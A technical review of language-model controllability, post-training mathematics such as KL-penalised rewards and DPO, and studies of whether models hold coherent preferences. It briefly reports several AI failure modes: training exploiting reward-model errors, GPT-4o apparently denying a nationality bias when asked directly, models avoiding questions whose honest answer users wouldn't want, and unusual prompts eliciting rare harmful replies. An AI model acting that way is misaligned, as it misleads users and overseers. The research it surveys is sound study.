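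$$\mathcal{R}^k(x_0) = \{\,y : \text{the model continues } u + x_0 \text{ with } y \text{ for some prompt } u,\ |u| \le k\,\}.$$

Text differs from the cart in three ways. It changes in whole tokens, while the cart's position and speed can take any value. A text that only grows can never return to its starting state, as the cart can, so it is more useful to ask which outputs are reachable than which states are. Each new token also comes from either the user or the model, whereas a push acts on the cart while it is already moving.

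Bhargava and colleagues call a model "output controllable" if prompts can make it produce every possible token sequence, whatever the starting text. Under greedy decoding, no model with a limited context window can meet this standard, because each prompt gives only one reply and there are more possible replies than prompts. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, for example, prompts of up to ten tokens can reach at most about one in 65,000 of the possible eleven-token replies. A more practical measure is the share of chosen targets that prompts of a given length can't reach.

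The division between system and input is a modelling choice. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) treats the prompt as the initial state and the model as a set of transition probabilities, which leaves nothing to control once generation begins. That description suits a model working through a problem alone, but the control description is better for a user choosing what to write.

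### A limit for one attention layer

Attention computes weighted averages, so a few added tokens can change its output only so much. Suppose $m$ tokens are fixed and a user puts $k$ control tokens before them. Let $a_i$ be the attention output at fixed position $i$ without the control tokens, and let $a_i^{\perp}$ be the part of it that is perpendicular to the desired output. To produce exactly the desired output, the control tokens must cancel this part. Bhargava and colleagues prove that they can't do so if, at any fixed position,

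$$\|a_i^{\perp}\| > k\,\gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{g_i}\,\sigma_V M_u, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $M_u$ and $M_x$ are the greatest lengths of the control tokens' and fixed tokens' vectors.
- $\sigma_Q$, $\sigma_K$ and $\sigma_V$ are the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices, which are the most that each matrix can stretch a vector. A control token's value vector therefore has a length of at most $\sigma_V M_u$.
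- $\alpha$ is an upper limit on the attention score between a fixed token's query and a control token's key, so $e^\alpha$ is the most weight a control token can get before the softmax normalises the weights.
- $g_i$ is the total weight, also before normalisation, that position $i$ gives to the fixed tokens.

The proof compares the two groups' weights. If the control tokens have a total weight $w$ before normalisation, they contribute a vector no longer than $\sigma_V M_u\, w/(g_i + w)$. Their presence also shrinks the fixed tokens' contribution to $a_i\, g_i/(g_i + w)$. Cancelling the perpendicular part therefore requires

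$$g_i\,\|a_i^{\perp}\| \;\le\; w\,\sigma_V M_u \;\le\; k\,e^{\alpha}\,\sigma_V M_u.$$

Dividing by $g_i$ gives the theorem. The limit grows in proportion to $k$ because each extra control token can add up to $e^\alpha$ to $w$. A larger $g_i$ lowers the limit, since the fixed tokens then have more weight to overcome. (The paper's discussion says at one point that this could make outputs easier to reach, but the formula implies the opposite.)

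For instance, if $\alpha = 2$, $g_i = 100$ and $\sigma_V M_u = 1$, then $\gamma_i$ is about 0.074. If the perpendicular part has length 0.5, no prompt of six or fewer tokens can cancel it. The theorem leaves open whether a seven-token prompt could.

The bound is often loose because it assumes that every control token achieves the highest conceivable score. If the control vectors and the fixed vectors have the same maximum length, $\|a_i^{\perp}\|$ is at most $\sigma_V M_u$ and $g_i$ is at most $m e^\alpha$. The condition then fails whenever $k \ge m$, so the theorem rules out no outputs when the prompt is at least as long as the fixed text. The theorem also covers only a single attention layer, without the residual stream or the MLP. Even in the last layer, a token can be reachable when one exact vector isn't, because many vectors give that token the highest logit.

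### Reaching a single token

Bhargava and colleagues studied complete models by running an automated search for prompts of up to ten tokens. They took pieces of Wikipedia text 8–32 tokens long and chose a target next token for each. They counted a target as reached if placing some prompt before the text made that target the model's most probable next token.

| Target | Falcon-7B | Llama-7B | Falcon-40B |
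|---|---|---|---|
| The token that actually came next | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most probable tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A random token from the vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The first row covers 5,000 texts for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40B. The second row covers only 25 texts, or 10 for Falcon-40B, each tested with 75 targets. In both tests, each extra prompt token reduced the remaining failures by roughly the same proportion.

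All these figures are lower bounds, because a target can be reachable even if the search finds no prompt for it. More than half of the random targets may be unreachable with ten tokens, or the search may have missed prompts that work.

The initial probability of a random target token did little to predict how long a prompt it needed. Adding four or fewer tokens made some of the least probable tokens in the vocabulary the most probable. Such prompts don't have to be meaningful sentences. A model may therefore produce an output under an unusual prompt even if that output is improbable under ordinary ones. But the experiment controlled only one token in models from 2023, and making "Paris" the next token doesn't determine what the model writes after it.

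### Steering a property of a reply

Most users don't need one exact token. They may want a reply that is short, or formal, and would accept many different wordings. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a study led by researchers at Apple, define controllability for such properties. Their dialogue process starts with an opening text $x_0$. The user and the model then take turns, and after $t$ turns

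$$x_t = \phi(x_{t-1}, \ldots, x_0;\; u_{t-1}, \ldots, u_0), \qquad y_t = h(x_t).$$

The state $x_t$ is now a complete reply, $u_t$ is a user's message, and the function $h$ measures the property to be controlled, such as length in characters. The reachable set contains the values of $y_t$ that some series of messages can produce from a given opening. The model is controllable on a set of values if it can reach all of them from every opening.

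Nobody can try every message, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the reachable set by sampling. They divide the possible values into $N$ bins and run $m$ conversations with randomly drawn requests. If a bin has a probability of at least $p$, the chance that all $m$ conversations miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing any such bin is then at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to have

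$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right).$$

With 100 bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ set to 0.05, this takes 149 conversations. The guarantee needs no information about the model's internals, but it covers only values that the chosen requests produce with probability at least $p$.

To estimate which values the model can reach from at least 90% of openings, the researchers then repeat the procedure from many openings and keep only the values that appear in every estimated set. A second theorem gives the number of openings, which is 57 if both of its error limits are 5%. Requiring a value to appear in every set is stricter than the stated aim. A value that the model can produce from exactly 90% of openings has only a 0.25% chance of appearing in all 57 sets. By the paper's own definitions, the estimate can leave out such values, although the paper claims it can't. Some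 low scores may therefore result from the strictness of the test rather than the limits of the model.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that current models are rarely controllable on simple tasks. In one task, they asked three models with 3–4 billion parameters to write a story at a given level of formality, from 0 to 100%. A separate neural network scored each story, and the next message gave the model this score and said whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the first request, no model covered the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B didn't.

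Feedback often led to overshooting. When asked for a formality of 96.31%, Qwen3-4B wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. After being told this was too formal, it changed "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", and finally back to "at once".

A model's results on one task didn't predict its results on another. When asked for sentences with a given average word length, from 2 to 10 letters, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B 7%. Qwen3-4B often produced stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". But it was the only one of the three that could reliably produce both even and odd numbers on request.

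Among Qwen3 models with 0.6–14 billion parameters, larger models covered more of the formality range. But when given no examples, even the largest missed the requested formality by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for random scores. Cheng and colleagues tested no language model above 14 billion parameters, so their results provide little evidence about the largest current systems.

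### Why both findings can be true

Bhargava and colleagues allowed any string of up to ten tokens and searched for one that made the model produce a particular target from a particular text. Cheng and colleagues used requests written from templates and required them to work from nearly every opening. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, because a prompt that produces the right output may not be one a user would write.

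Suppose a user wants a string of seven characters. The user could write one and ask the model to repeat it, which would probably work, but the user would have done the task. If the user asks for "a string of seven characters", the model has to come up with a suitable string itself. Cheng and colleagues confirmed by hand that some input could produce the formality scores they requested, so the failures on that task show that the models responded poorly to the requests, not that no prompt could have produced the scores.

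Controllability also differs from following instructions. A model that wrote informal stories when asked for formal ones, and formal stories when asked for informal ones, would still count as controllable because it could reach every level of formality. Cheng and colleagues therefore measured separately how closely replies matched requests. SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as asked, but it wasn't controllable on this task because it failed from some openings.

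A company that needs replies of a certain length should care about the failures with ordinary requests. Someone trying to prevent harmful replies should care more about the unusual prompts, because even a model that follows ordinary requests badly may produce a very improbable output in response to an unusual prompt.

### Greedy choice, fixed models and measured outputs

Under greedy decoding, a prompt either produces a given output or doesn't. If a program samples from the full distribution, every output is reachable in principle, so the definition of reachability excludes nothing unless it includes a minimum probability. Cheng and colleagues set this minimum with $p$. When they sampled replies, the differences between models and tasks were similar to those under greedy decoding, although the replies matched the requests less closely.

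The definitions also assume that the model stays the same. Further training changes the reachable set, and a new system prompt or tool can change it too. Cheng and colleagues point out that the guarantees in *GenCtrl* hold only for the requests, openings and measurement that the researchers chose.

A program can count characters exactly, but a formality score is an estimate from another network. "wow i'm so tired of this weather" scored 12% and "i'm really fed up with the rain today" scored 25%, although many readers would find them equally informal. Steering the score is therefore not quite the same as steering formality. Properties such as truthfulness are even harder to measure.

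Even with perfect measurement, a test can miss rare outputs. If one request in a thousand led to a dangerous reply, a test with 149 conversations would have only a 14% chance of producing one. A user who deliberately looks for unusual prompts isn't drawing requests from the tested distribution, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

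## How post-training reshapes the output distribution

Post-training changes a model's parameters, and with them the probability of every possible reply, whereas a prompt steers the model while its parameters stay fixed. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) reviews the main post-training methods. Some use reinforcement learning, with a reward from either a model of human preferences or a program that checks the answer. Others fine-tune the model on its own successful replies, or train it directly on pairs of replies that people have ranked.

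### Two ways to define an action

Describing a language model as a policy, a rule for selecting actions, requires deciding whether an action is the next token or the whole reply.

If each token is an action, a 500-token reply takes 500 actions, and the reward usually arrives only after the last. If the whole reply is one action, the model acts once per prompt, as in a contextual bandit. By the chain rule, both descriptions give every reply the same probability. The whole-reply version simplifies the mathematics, while the token version can show which tokens led to the reward. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard training on human feedback mixes the two, because it learns a reward for whole replies and then optimises token by token.

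A language model can also choose moves in a task, such as crossing an icy grid without falling into a hole. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, write the policy, or rule for choosing each move, as $\pi(s) = O(f(I(s)))$. Here $I$ turns the position $s$ on the grid into a prompt, $f$ is the model, and $O$ extracts a move such as "left" from the reply. The policy therefore depends on the prompt's wording and the program that reads the reply, as well as the model.

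### The best policy under a penalty

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of reply $y$ to some prompt, and $r(y)$ the reward. If training maximises only the expected reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the replies with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and note that even a perfect reward function would cause it. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model:

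$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The divergence is the expected value of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, so both terms fit into one expectation:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator isn't a probability distribution, but dividing it by its sum over all replies, $Z$, makes it one:

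$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof.

Suppose a model gives two replies probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The second reply's weight becomes $0.1 \times e^{2} \approx 0.74$, while the first keeps 0.9. Dividing each weight by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. This policy scores 0.25 on the objective, compared with 0.10 for the unchanged model and −0.15 for always giving the second reply. With $\beta = 1$, the second reply's probability would rise only to 0.23, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it would exceed 0.999.

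Two replies with equal rewards keep the same ratio of probabilities, so the optimum preserves the variety among equally good replies. A very improbable reply needs a very large reward to become likely. In this example, a reply that starts with probability $10^{-10}$ would need a reward of about 11.5 to reach even odds, and one that starts at zero would stay at zero.

### The reward as evidence

The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues therefore interpret training as updating the model on the assumption that its replies are good. In the simplest case, a strict rule such as never swearing, the likelihood is 0 for replies that break the rule and 1 for the rest, which keep their relative probabilities. Drawing replies from the starting model and discarding those that swear gives exactly the same distribution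 without training.

Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning because maximising reward without the KL penalty degrades a model, whereas other methods that minimise a divergence work well. Later practice weakens this argument, since many training runs on tasks with checkable answers omit the penalty and still raise accuracy. The Bayesian reading remains correct for the penalised objective, but developers choose the reward that serves as evidence, and it need not contain any information about the world.

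### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

In the example, $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ is 0.75 for the second reply and −0.25 for the first, which recovers the reward difference of 1. Training data for DPO consist of pairs in which people preferred reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$. A common model of such choices sets the probability of this preference to $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. A difference of 1 means that people would prefer the better reply 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so the unknown $Z$ cancels, and the loss for each pair is

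$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right).$$

Developers can minimise this loss like any other, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. The loss can fall even if both replies become less probable, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls further.

### Values for single tokens

A whole-reply reward doesn't say how the probability of each token should change. In the token version, each context $s$ has a value $V(s)$, which summarises the rewards still available from there:

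$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{(r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{(r(s,a)+V(s'))/\beta}.$$

Here $s'$ is the context after adding token $a$, and the value of a finished reply is zero. The equation for $V$ is a form of the soft Bellman equation, called "soft" because it averages over actions instead of taking only the best one.

Suppose a reply begins with A or B, each with probability 0.5, and the model then reaches a correct answer 20% of the time after A and 60% after B. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and $\beta = 0.5$, the values are 0.41 after A and 0.79 after B. The probability of A therefore falls to 0.32 and that of B rises to 0.68, although neither token is rewarded directly.

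Rafailov and colleagues show that any language model's logits can be read as the optimal values of its next tokens under some reward function. This holds even for a model with random parameters, so it isn't evidence that training gave the model that reward as a goal.

The optimum $\pi^*$ is also an energy-based model, which gives each text a number called its energy, $U(y)$, and a probability proportional to $e^{-U(y)}$. Here the energy is $-\log\pi_0(y) - r(y)/\beta$. An energy-based model scores complete texts, whereas a language model generates one token at a time. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) uses the soft Bellman equation to establish an exact one-to-one correspondence between the two. Next-token probabilities can therefore account for all possible continuations, though a real network may not be able to compute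 the values this requires.

### Where training departs from the formula

Training finds $\pi^*$ only if it samples enough replies, runs to convergence and uses a network that can represent the result. In practice, it often samples just eight replies per problem. A correct reply with a probability of 0.001 has less than a 1% chance of appearing among them, and training can't reinforce a reply it doesn't sample.

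Many training runs also stop early. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. The penalties can increase the measured reward at the same distance, but not the true reward.

The measured reward is an approximation. Korbak and colleagues cite projects in which people comparing replies agreed only 68–72% of the time, and they warn that training can exploit a reward model's errors. An answer checker avoids some of these problems, but it can still reward a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning.

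### New abilities, or old ones made likelier?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with checkable answers teaches a model to solve new problems. They often measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled replies is correct. If each reply is correct with probability $p$, the chance of solving a problem within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A problem that a model solves 1% of the time adds little to pass@1, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

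*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how models performed on mathematics, code and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, rose to the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. In another test, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

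Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, raised pass@k at every $k$, so the measure can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely and adds no fundamentally new ones. Their direct evidence that the base model would have written the trained model's solutions is more limited, covering only two problems.

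The policy that maximizes the objective never lowers the chance of solving a training problem, with or without the penalty. The fall in pass@256 must therefore come from how training proceeds, including which replies it samples and how an update for one problem affects others.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss of diversity to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight replies is correct, the estimated chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model samples most often. In their experiments, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number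 of others. Some of these changes could be chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

Their stronger evidence comes from changing the training. When they updated the model only on problems where none of the eight replies was correct, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. These updates can only make wrong replies less likely, since there is no correct one to reinforce. The researchers then designed Bayesian Boundary Gating, which gives a problem more weight the less often the model solves it. The table compares this method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each reply against others to the same prompt.

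| Benchmark | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Base | 64.5% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500 | GRPO | 77.5% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| MATH-500 | Boundary Gating | 75.6% | 91.6% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | 7.4% | 26.4% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 | GRPO | 10.8% | 26.3% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Boundary Gating | 9.9% | 32.0% | 63.3% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the new method's gain of 10 points at $k = 256$ amounts to three problems. On the other three benchmarks, it scored at most slightly higher than the base model at that $k$.

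In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch, so they knew what it had seen before reinforcement learning. It learned single rewriting steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a target symbol within 256 tokens. The hardest problems were too long to solve one step at a time, and the original model solved none of them in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts by combining steps, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a".

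The same pattern appeared when Qwen3-4B simplified logical circuits. On four levels of problems too long for the step-by-step method to fit within the token limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any, even in 1,024 attempts. On 7 of 9 circuits, the trained model also correctly used a shortcut that training had never required. These are good examples of new procedures. But the problems were hard because of the token limit, so the experiments show that a model can learn shorter solutions, not that it can learn to solve problems it couldn't solve at any length.

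The small model developed these shortcuts reliably only if its pretraining text had contained runs of consecutive reductions. The same number scattered through the text wasn't enough. This fits the theoretical argument in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) that reinforcement learning needs some initial chance of success, which shrinks exponentially with the length of the solution. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes ten steps about once in a thousand attempts and thirty steps about once in a billion. Training on short problems first can raise its success rate on longer ones enough for it to learn from them.

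Results from other settings are also mixed. *KARL* (2026), which trained a model to search for information with tools, reports gains at every $k$. After three rounds of training, the model's best score in two attempts was higher than the original model's best score in sixteen. But Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up at more than sixteen attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the final output distribution but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that are linked to reasoning and emerged only during training.

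Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. The softmax gives every reply some probability, so strictly speaking a base model can already produce any solution, but one it would write once in a billion attempts is unavailable in practice. By that practical standard, reinforcement learning can add abilities, but ordinary training on mathematics problems mostly makes existing solutions more reliable and loses some rare ones.

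### Diversity and calibration

Much of the loss of diversity comes late in training, when accuracy has nearly stopped improving. Chen and colleagues found that, averaged over two mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early therefore preserves some diversity with little loss of accuracy.

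Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems at large $k$. When they trained with a small penalty for departing from the base model ($\beta = 0.001$), pass@1 was similar to training without a penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. This is further evidence that real training doesn't reach the optimum, which would preserve the relative probabilities of correct solutions.

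Rewarding correct answers can also harm calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. Suppose a model can't tell certain questions apart. It gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3, and A is right 70% of the time. The average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula raises the probability of A to 0.84. Accuracy improves from 58% to 64% because the model gives the better answer more often, but A is still right only 70% of the time. Without a penalty, the probability of A would rise to 1.

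Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, report that reinforcement learning with checkable answers harms calibration. Their alternative trains a model to match the statistics of reference answers instead of maximising a reward. In their experiments, it was as accurate as reinforcement learning and improved perplexity.

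## Whether models have preferences and goals

A language model selects a token at every step, so it is always making decisions in the minimal sense of following a policy. The same is true of any network, even one with random parameters. Describing a model as having preferences is useful only if a short list of them predicts choices that nobody has observed yet. Researchers who test this say a model prefers A to B if it tends to choose A, whatever the cause.

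### What expected-utility theory requires

Expected-utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice, places three main requirements on a decision-maker:

- Completeness: for any two outcomes, the decision-maker prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C to a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of C. The same holds for any other outcome C and any other chance above zero.

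John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a decision-maker's preferences meet these requirements and a technical condition called continuity, each outcome can be assigned a utility such that the decision-maker always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Someone who violates the requirements by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original item, three pennies poorer.

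Researchers test language models with forced choices, prompts that describe two outcomes and ask for only "A" or "B". To check transitivity, they look for cycles among sets of three outcomes. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. Completeness is harder to check, since a forced choice yields an answer even when the model has no preference. One indirect sign is whether the model picks the same outcome when the options are swapped. Independence means that mixing each of two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one is preferred, so testing it requires choices between lotteries. It holds automatically if a lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, because the third option then adds the same amount to both mixtures.

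### Utilities that vary from trial to trial

A model that samples its tokens may choose A on one trial and B on the next. Random-utility models allow for this by treating each utility as a random draw. In the version that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) use in *Utility Engineering*, the utility of outcome $x$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

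$$P_{xy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s_{xy}}\right), \qquad s_{xy} = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}.$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

Suppose a model chooses A over B in 70% of trials and B over C in 70%, and all the variances are equal. Since $\Phi(0.524) = 0.70$, each pair's mean utilities differ by 0.524 on the formula's scale. A and C therefore differ by 1.049, and the model should choose A over C in about 85% of trials. If it instead chose C over A in 70% of trials, no such utilities could match all three results. The best fit would give the outcomes equal means and predict 50% for every pair. Researchers therefore fit the utilities to some pairs and test them on others.

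The fit also estimates how far apart outcomes are in utility, which a plain ranking doesn't. If a model chooses A over B in 95% of trials, their utilities are further apart than if it chooses A in 60%. Researchers can then test whether the utility of an even chance of A or C is halfway between the utilities of A and C.

### Coherence and model size

Mazeika and colleagues asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so an algorithm selected the most informative ones, mainly pairs with similar fitted utilities. In most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times, and they averaged over both orders of the options.

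Larger models had more decisive preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The largest models had cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately. The utility these models assigned to a lottery was closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, whether the prompt gave the probabilities or the model had to estimate them, such as the chance of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election. This is indirect evidence for independence, but the average error can be small even if there are many individual violations.

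The utilities also had some predictive value outside forced choices. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models' answers matched their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Linear probes could also recover the utilities from the internal vectors of larger models. As with other probes, this doesn't show that the network uses the information to choose. A network that predicts human writing has to represent which outcomes people welcome, even if it has no preferences of its own.

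Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference when asked directly. They derived the ratio by fitting the curve $U = a \ln N + b$ to the utilities of saving $N$ people. On a logarithmic curve, modest differences in utility become large ratios. With $a = 0.5$, for instance, a utility gap of 1.15 between two countries implies a ratio of ten to one. The bias may be real, but the size of the ratio depends heavily on the choice of curve.

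### A stricter test of coherence

Philosophers often object that fitting a utility function to a set of choices shows little, because one can be fitted to many different sets. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore tested whether models' preferences extend consistently to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a ladder of seven steps. A ladder about an endangered frog, for example, might run from extinction to full recovery. After checks by people and another model, 100 ladders remained.

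The models then chose between each step and 30 fixed outcomes, in 20 trials per pair. A model that prefers the frog's partial recovery to some other outcome should also prefer its full recovery to that outcome. The share of trials in which the model chooses the frog should therefore never fall from one step to the next. Across 16 model configurations, this held for only 59.5% of the seven-step curves on average. Yet when models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time. A fall in the curve therefore usually reflects a cycle, in which the model prefers full recovery to partial recovery, partial recovery to the other outcome, and the other outcome to full recovery.

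| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Coherence didn't rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 family. Written reasoning helped five of these six models, but it made GLM-4.5-Hybrid less coherent.

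The test is strict because a single fall in six steps fails a curve. If each step had an independent 8% chance of a fall, only 61% of curves would pass. But the test is also lenient, because a completely flat curve passes. Opus 4.6 has the highest score and notably flat average curves, so some of its apparent coherence may come from ignoring the differences between steps. Most models responded to those differences. In about 95% of ladders, knowing the step helped predict choices that the researchers had held back.

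The disagreement with Mazeika and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. They sampled cycles from a list of very different outcomes, but neighbouring steps on a ladder are often close in value, and a random-utility model predicts the most reversals between such options. A rough utility scale summarises these models' choices well, but it predicts close decisions poorly.

### Wording and option order

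Mazeika and colleagues tested whether changing how a question was presented altered the choices GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made. They translated the question into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased it, relabelled the options and put it after long software logs. The utilities inferred from the models' choices remained strongly correlated across these versions. This supports a stable average ranking, though individual choices can still flip when the correlation is high.

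The order of the options mattered more. On close decisions, GPT-4o often answered "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when forced to choose. As evidence, they found that the utilities predicted other choices much better after averaging over both orders, which counts a constant "A" as choosing each outcome 50% of the time. The interpretation is plausible for close decisions, but the averaging also hides an inconsistency that a user would encounter.

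### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model can state a preference without having to act on it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore required 20 models to begin the task they chose. In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a given number of times and doing it twice as many times. For temperature conversions, the options ranged from 5 or 10 to 80 or 160. With output length held equal across tasks, models chose the smaller number more often for tedious tasks, such as temperature conversion, than for creative ones, such as writing crossword clues. This difference was larger in more capable models.

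In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The gap between their most and least preferred categories of question was typically large enough that they would choose the favourite 97% of the time. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. They almost always preferred what Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions, written to elicit the kind of text that models produce when free to write anything.

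The leisure result could arise without a desire for leisure, because the free writing and the later choices may both reflect which texts the model assigns the highest probability. The free writing also didn't predict behaviour in other settings. When asked to write about anything, the 20 models produced 400 essays, and Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 20, labelled 84% of them "contemplative". When given a computer and free time instead, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to make mathematical visualisations and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

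More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions (a correlation of −0.67). Removing models with a strong bias towards one position weakened this correlation only to −0.60, but the correlation for occupational tasks dropped to −0.25, which could easily be chance in a sample of 13. Wang and colleagues keep the biased models in their main analysis because a choice that depends on position is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable, but part of the gain in coherence may therefore come from reduced position bias rather than from forming preferences.

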